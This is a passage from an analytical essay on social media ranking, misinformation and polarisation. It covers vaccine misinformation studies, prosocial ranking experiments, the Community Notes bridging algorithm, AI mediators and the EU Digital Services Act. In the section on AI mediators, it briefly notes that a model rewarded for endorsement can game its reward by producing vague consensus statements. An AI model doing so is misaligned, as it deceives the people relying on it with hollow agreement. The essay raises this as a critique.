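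Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024), in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, used data on actual vaccinations. They matched 26 million tweets about COVID-19 to US counties, and a classifier labelled 2.2 million of them antivaccine. They then estimated each county's exposure to antivaccine tweets based on where its users' retweets came from, and fitted an epidemic model in which exposure makes some people unwilling to be vaccinated. They estimated that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021 (95% credible interval 572,000 to 926,000), resulting in at least 430 deaths. The death count excludes people whom the unvaccinated infected and any deaths after August.

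The model also estimates that 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated over the same period, so antivaccine tweets account for less than 3% of them. The researchers allowed for each county's initial reluctance and for a nationwide trend. When they shuffled exposure among counties, the effect disappeared, as it should if the pattern is real. But even that share may be too high, because people tend to retweet those who share their politics. If local politicians' statements were turning conservative counties against the vaccine faster than others, and users there mostly retweeted people in similar counties, the model could attribute the politicians' influence to the tweets.

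### Why tracked browsing shows no effect

If social media misled people on a large scale, heavy users should have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in two panels of Americans who let YouGov track their devices. One panel covered the 2020 election. The other focused on the pandemic, with seven monthly surveys from December 2020 to June 2021 and usable tracking data for 1,010 people.

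Before each survey, the researchers picked news stories that had recently drawn high engagement on social media and wrote a statement of each story's central claim. Participants rated these claims from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Their scores could range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and averaged about 0.75. Their tracked use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram had no significant relationship with the score in either panel, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. Those who *reported* using YouTube or Twitter more did very slightly better in the pandemic panel, which Li and colleagues attribute to such reports being unreliable.

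This is good evidence against a large, widespread effect of time spent on social media. It doesn't contradict Allen and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A reader could correctly rate the headline about the doctor as true and still cancel her vaccination appointment because of it.

Li and colleagues also measured how long people spent on each platform, but not what they saw there. Two people can each spend an hour on YouTube, one watching football and the other warnings about vaccines. The researchers note that a small number of people consume most of the false information online, so an effect limited to them could disappear in the average. The pandemic panel consisted of volunteers willing to have their browsing tracked, who may be unusual in other ways.

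An experiment cited by Li and colleagues also had mixed results. People who gave up Facebook in 2020 no longer saw the accurate reporting or the rumours on the platform. They knew less about current news but became somewhat better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

### Whether algorithms added to the harm

Allen and colleagues counted how often people saw each link, but didn't measure how many of those views the ranking caused. Suppose the story about the doctor would have had 40 million views in a chronological feed instead of 54.9 million, and each view lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1 percentage point. The ranking would then have added 14.9 million views, and about 149,000 fewer people would have intended to get vaccinated. If the story would have had 60 million views in a chronological feed, the ranking would have reduced the harm.

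Ranking algorithms could either increase or reduce people's exposure to unreliable material. Engagement-based ranking rewards alarming headlines because they attract comments and shares. But Facebook lowered the ranking of flagged posts, and in an experiment in autumn 2020, users with a chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed, although Meta's emergency measures were in force for part of that time.

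Browsing records from before the pandemic suggest that the type of algorithm matters. The Communication Initiative summarises research in which people had been on Google immediately before 11.2% of visits to ordinary web pages about vaccines, but only 6.3% of visits to vaccine-sceptical pages. Visits to sceptical pages were associated with webmail and, less strongly, Facebook. A search engine also ranks content, but in response to a user's query. Email mostly delivers what people choose to send each other.

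*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical communities wrote about 25% of the tweets in its sample before Twitter introduced its moderation policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets were also retweeted more often, going from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Twitter's ranking algorithm may have contributed, but the same figures could result from followers becoming more committed.

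Some influential messages could reach an audience without algorithmic ranking. *Public Attitudes About COVID-19 in Response to President Trump's Social Media Posts* suggests that some people adjusted their beliefs in response to the president's tweets, which his followers would also have seen in a chronological feed. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites research on how the television channel Fox News affected physical distancing. Explanations that blame algorithms for the partisan split over the pandemic also need to include the influence of a president and a broadcaster who could reach millions of people directly.

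### Climate change and the problem of timing

Climate change is even harder to attribute to algorithms, because the political conflict is older than they are. The United States ratified the 1987 treaty to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals within a year, but it never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases. Ranked social media feeds played no part in either outcome. American Democrats and Republicans were already far apart on global warming by 2008, eight years before Twitter stopped showing its timeline in chronological order.

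The Association for Psychological Science notes that the broad public support that helped protect the ozone layer has been harder to build for the climate, and that people's political identity now predicts whether they trust climate science. The response to climate change has therefore split along party lines, at least in the United States. Well-organised political opposition is part of the reason. This opposition is a deliberate campaign rather than a misaligned algorithm, although an algorithm may later help spread its message.

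The split began before ranked feeds existed, so they could not have started it, but they could still prolong it. If polarisation sustains itself once it has begun, a feed that keeps the two sides hostile might prevent a recovery. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same country over the same twenty years without ranked feeds.

Methods for measuring the effects of misinformation during the pandemic don't transfer easily to climate change. A vaccination is a personal decision with a date and a place, so researchers can count how many people refused. Most climate policy depends on laws, where a change in opinion may have no effect or a decisive one. For example, misleading posts might reduce support for a carbon tax by 2 points. The tax would still pass if it would otherwise have won 60% of the vote, but it would fail if it would have won 51%. Multiplying the number of views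 by the persuasive effect per view gives the number of minds changed, but whether that changes a collective decision depends on the margin.

### Countries and states that used the same platforms

People in many countries used Facebook, YouTube and Twitter during the pandemic, so the platforms alone can't explain why some countries became more divided over it than others. In the trial by Loomba and colleagues, British and American participants reacted to misinformation almost identically. If misinformation deters people in the two countries about equally, any difference in how many refused vaccination would have to come from something else, such as how much misinformation they saw, what their leaders told them or how well the health service ran its campaign.

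Political leaders seem to play an important part in whether the public agrees about a danger. In the first weeks of the pandemic, Canada's parties agreed that COVID-19 was dangerous, and so did their supporters. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, played down the danger. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that Brazilian municipalities where he won a larger share of the first-round vote had higher peaks of excess deaths. The association held for both the 2018 and the 2022 election. Because the study compares municipalities rather than individuals, it doesn't prove that the people who died were his voters. Canada and Brazil also differ in many ways besides their leaders.

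American states make a closer comparison because they share a language, a national government, news channels and platforms. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* covers January 2020 to July 2022. A state's death rate had no significant association with its governor's party, and Republicans governed five of the ten states with the lowest standardised death rates. But states where more people had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths on average. A governor's party evidently mattered less than voters' own loyalties, which a president can influence more than a governor can.

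Ohio was one of those ten states, but it also accounted for most of the partisan gap in deaths that Wallace and colleagues found. A state can do well overall while one group of its residents does much worse than another, and comparing state averages would miss this.

The same study of states suggests that strong institutions help only if people are willing to use them. Having more doctors and fewer uninsured people was linked to higher vaccination rates in states that voted for Joe Biden, but not in states that voted for Donald Trump. Elder and O'Brian describe a possible reason. Americans on the right now express less trust in their own doctors, are less willing to seek care for problems unrelated to COVID-19, and have more doubts about medicines for chronic illness. Better access to care is unlikely to help people who don't believe what their doctors tell them. These patterns are correlations,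 however, and Elder and O'Brian call their findings purely descriptive.

Americans' response to the pandemic clearly split along party lines, and misleading content online probably deterred a substantial number of people from getting vaccinated, though they may have been a small share of all who refused. Researchers still don't know what algorithms added. They could find out by randomly assigning people to different feeds during a vaccination campaign and then checking their vaccination records, which none of these studies did.

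## Changing what the systems optimise

If a feed does harm because of its objective, a better objective should reduce the harm. Changing the objective is therefore also a way to test whether it causes the harm, as long as the change affects what people see.

### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms that promote "prosocial" posts, meaning those that are informative, constructive or appealing across political divides. Three came from a competition judged by academics. The organisers chose the other two, which use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded the project. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that applied one of the five algorithms to their feeds or, for the control group, left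 the feeds unchanged.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals sounded conservative, or the reverse | Not significant |
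| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add news | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, as the researchers had planned, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found on X, but that figure counted only ratings of the other party, and on that measure the new effect is smaller.

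People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with opponents, support for partisan violence or beliefs about opponents' support for it. People's knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among those whose feeds contained extra news.

With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X means that its own ranking wasn't the best possible at keeping people on the site. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

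However, users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of this drop. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer" and adds that the teams had little chance to test their rankings on users beforehand.

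The result on polarisation is fairly fragile. The study had ten primary outcomes, and if they were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. All five rankings pointed towards less polarisation. This is reassuring, but less so than five separate experiments would be, because all five rankings were compared with the same control group. The plan that Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered for the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* allowed for up to 12,000 people, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably didn't bias the comparison, but it made small effects harder to measure.

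The experiment provides evidence that changing what a feed promotes can make people a little less hostile, but it gives weaker support for any particular change. Of the two rankings with a significant effect, one added news and the other combined bridging with removing insults from the top of the feed. The two that relied on bridging alone had no significant effect. The sample was too small to show whether any ranking was better than another.

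### Whether so small an effect matters

A change of 1.5 degrees equals roughly two and a half years of the long-run rise in American affective polarisation. A small shift in the average can have a larger proportional effect at the extremes. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and everyone on a platform with 100 million users becomes 0.027 standard deviations less hostile. The number of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from about 2.28 million to 2.13 million, a drop of 6%. But the most hostile people may not respond like everyone else, and the experiment's null result on support for violence is a reason not to expect much change in this group.

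Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If it covered half of participants' use and the effect grows in proportion to coverage, full coverage would double the effect from 1.5 degrees to 3. If people also pick up half of any change in their friends' feelings, the effect would double again to 6 degrees, or about a fifth of the rise in the American gap between 1978 and 2020. Both multipliers are guesses, and the estimate leaves out any change in what writers post.

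One-off treatments have larger effects that soon fade, but a ranking can keep having an effect for as long as it is used. The project's announcement goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". However, the surveys took place while the new rankings were still in use, and they don't show that the effect continues after the ranking is switched off or that it grows.

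### How bridging works in Community Notes

Bridging-based ranking orders content by approval from people who usually disagree. Its largest working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software predicts each rating with this formula:

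predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without labels for left or right, and raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints. If a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. X publishes a note only if its quality is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

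Suppose two notes correct a post about a flood wall, and each has 40 ratings, all "helpful", which counts as 1. Note A's raters are all on the left (viewpoint −1). Note B's are 20 people on the left and 20 on the right (viewpoint +1). The overall mean is 0.2 and all the raters are of average leniency, so the software has to account for the remaining 0.8 of each rating.

A quality of 0.8 would explain the approval of Note A, but so would a viewpoint of −0.8, because multiplying it by the raters' viewpoint of −1 also gives 0.8. We can't tell from the ratings which is correct, because nobody on the right has rated the note. The software chooses by penalising large values. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that it penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. Only quality can explain why both sides liked Note B, because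 any viewpoint that raised the predicted ratings on one side would lower them on the other.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found it helpful | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Estimated quality | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Estimated viewpoint | −0.64 | 0 |
| Passes both tests | No | Yes |

Another 40 approving ratings from the left would barely change Note A's quality, and even an unlimited number could not lift it above 0.8/6, or about 0.13. Until February 2022, X (then Twitter) published any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful, so it would have published Note A.

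"Quality" here means the part of raters' approval that their viewpoints don't explain. The formula has no term for whether a note is true, so its accuracy depends on the raters.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The raters seem to do well. In research that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. Notes also reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

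But most notes never appear. Of 857,256 notes that users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, published 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. It also reports that published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, whereas reposts on X have a half-life of about 6 hours.

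These limits greatly reduce the total effect. If a note halves sharing once it appears, but 80% of the sharing has already happened, it prevents 10% of the post's total spread. If notes appear on only 13% of the posts for which they are proposed, and those posts are as widely shared as the rest, notes prevent about 1.3% of the spread of all such posts. This fits research cited by Laprevotte, in which the programme's roll-out only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

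Part of the delay comes from the penalty on quality, which pulls a note's score towards zero until it has many ratings. With eight ratings instead of 40, four from each side and all "helpful", Note B would score 0.38 and stay hidden. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other test and found that a third would reach the required score if they got enough further ratings like those they already had. Many never get them, because raters move on to newer posts.

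Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. Used alongside the current system, this rule would have published 39% more notes. Raters whom X had shown notes at random found the extra notes about as helpful as those that only the current system publishes (86% in both cases). The rule would also have made it harder for one hostile account to block a note, but easier for five accounts working together to get one published. They succeeded with 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under the current algorithm.

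A new objective can also change the people who contribute. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging in 2022. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who were active in both periods. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often, but less along party lines. Outside evaluators rated the later notes higher, but the sample was only 160 notes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The platform also grew and changed in other ways during those months, so the algorithm may not explain all of these differences.

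Raters also have a reason to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes how someone who marks a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm later rejects the note. A rater who tries to predict the algorithm's decision is no longer judging independently, which loses some of the benefit of having many raters.

The formula also places viewpoints on a single dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X does this to avoid fitting noise. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that this can fail where religion, language or caste divides people as well as party. For example, left-wing and right-wing users who all belong to the ethnic majority might approve a misleading note about a minority, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

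### AI mediators

Bridging software selects from what people have already written, while an AI mediator writes something new for them to agree on. The best-known one is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the town should build a flood wall. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then revises it. The second model is a reward model, like those used to train chatbots to please their users. But here it is used to find a statement that the whole group will accept, so a draft that pleases one member at the expense of the others scores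 poorly.

Participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more than their share. Since 56% is only a little better than an even split, the machine's main advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups that have no human mediator available.

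*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never talk to each other. They may agree on a text without learning to deal with the neighbours who disagreed. The machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives do this work. Participants' attention would then no longer be a limit, but they would also be much less likely to change their minds.

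Other critics dispute the objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion. A model rewarded for endorsement can also game the reward by producing vague statements. Everyone in town might endorse "We should take flooding seriously and spend responsibly", and the council would still not know whether to build the wall. Members can object to such a statement during the round of criticism, but only if they notice how vague it is.

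### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses the objective indirectly. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic debate and elections. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, such as a chronological one, and Article 27 requires such settings to be easy to find and change. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* explains.

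A Dutch digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, has enforced users' right to a feed without profiling in court. Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and didn't save the user's choice, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). On 2 October 2025, shortly before a national election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to fix this within two weeks. SpaceDaily reports that the penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026 and lost its appeal in March. The appeal court raised the maximum to €10 million because the first was "an insufficient incentive for compliance", according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

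This right protects people's freedom to choose, but it may do little about polarisation. Most people keep the default setting. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, switching users to a chronological feed did not change their attitudes, and it showed them more content from untrustworthy sources.

The duty to reduce systemic risks could apply to how feeds are ranked, but regulators have so far used it mainly on other harms. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that the first fine under the Act, imposed on X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Outsiders can't test a feed's effects without that access. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrections in July 2026.

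The European Commission criticised recommender systems in three preliminary findings in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's addictive design, a charge the company called "entirely meritless", according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. In July it made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook. On 6 November it objected to "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. All three findings concern users' health rather than political debate, and none is final.

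Political harm would be harder to prove. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what the Act can achieve on contested harms if regulators struggle with a clear one. Her example is X's chatbot Grok, which produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Everyone agrees that such images are harmful, whereas a regulator who wanted to change how a feed ranks political content would have to rely on effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The Commission has issued guidelines on protecting elections, but they don't specify what platforms should optimise instead.

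### Why platforms may not change on their own

A company bears the costs of a better ranking, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. If 100 million people each spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, their combined time there would fall by about 600,000 hours a day, and they would see fewer advertisements. Nobody would pay Meta for making the country slightly friendlier. A company might also worry that users would move to a rival with a more exciting feed, as some did in the experiment that hid toxic posts.

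The increase in time spent on X shows that the conflict doesn't always arise. It may not persuade a company, though, since time on a desktop computer isn't revenue and users liked the new feeds slightly less. Companies do sometimes use such signals. According to Stray and colleagues, Meta once used approval from diverse groups to help rank comments.

Some members of the project are now building open-source software called GreenEarth that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose prosocial feeds or create their own. This approach doesn't require persuading a large company. But the people who choose such a feed may already be the least hostile.

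### Who decides what counts as prosocial

Somebody has to choose the new objective, and the choice is political. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academics judged the entries, and one team set its filters by labelling posts by hand. The team's system did not recommend posts that a language model rated as strongly partisan in either direction. All the participants had agreed to join an experiment, but a platform might change everyone's feed without asking them.

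Demoting outrage can make it harder for people with good reason to be angry to be heard. A woman whose house has flooded three times may write furiously that the council ignored her warnings. A ranking that penalises moral outrage would place her post below a calm one from a taxpayer who lives on a hill and has lost nothing. Bridging has a related weakness, because a rule that requires approval from both sides will hide a correction when one side is badly mistaken. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on low-stakes posts, while the most polarising falsehoods often go unanswered.

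Stray and colleagues reply that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or enforce consensus. A defender could add that engagement-based ranking isn't neutral either, since it already favours some speakers over others and nobody voted for it. That is a good argument against leaving feeds as they are, but it doesn't give researchers or companies the right to choose for everyone. Letting governments choose is risky, because a ruling party could define criticism of itself as divisive.

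People who disagree about the right objective might still agree on a fair way to choose it, with published rules, independent tests and a right of appeal. X set a useful precedent by releasing the code and ratings behind Community Notes, which allowed outsiders to find out how many good notes never appear. A platform could go further and let a randomly selected panel of users choose among rankings that researchers have already tested. The panel might decide whether 1.5 degrees less partisan hostility justifies a slightly less pleasant feed.
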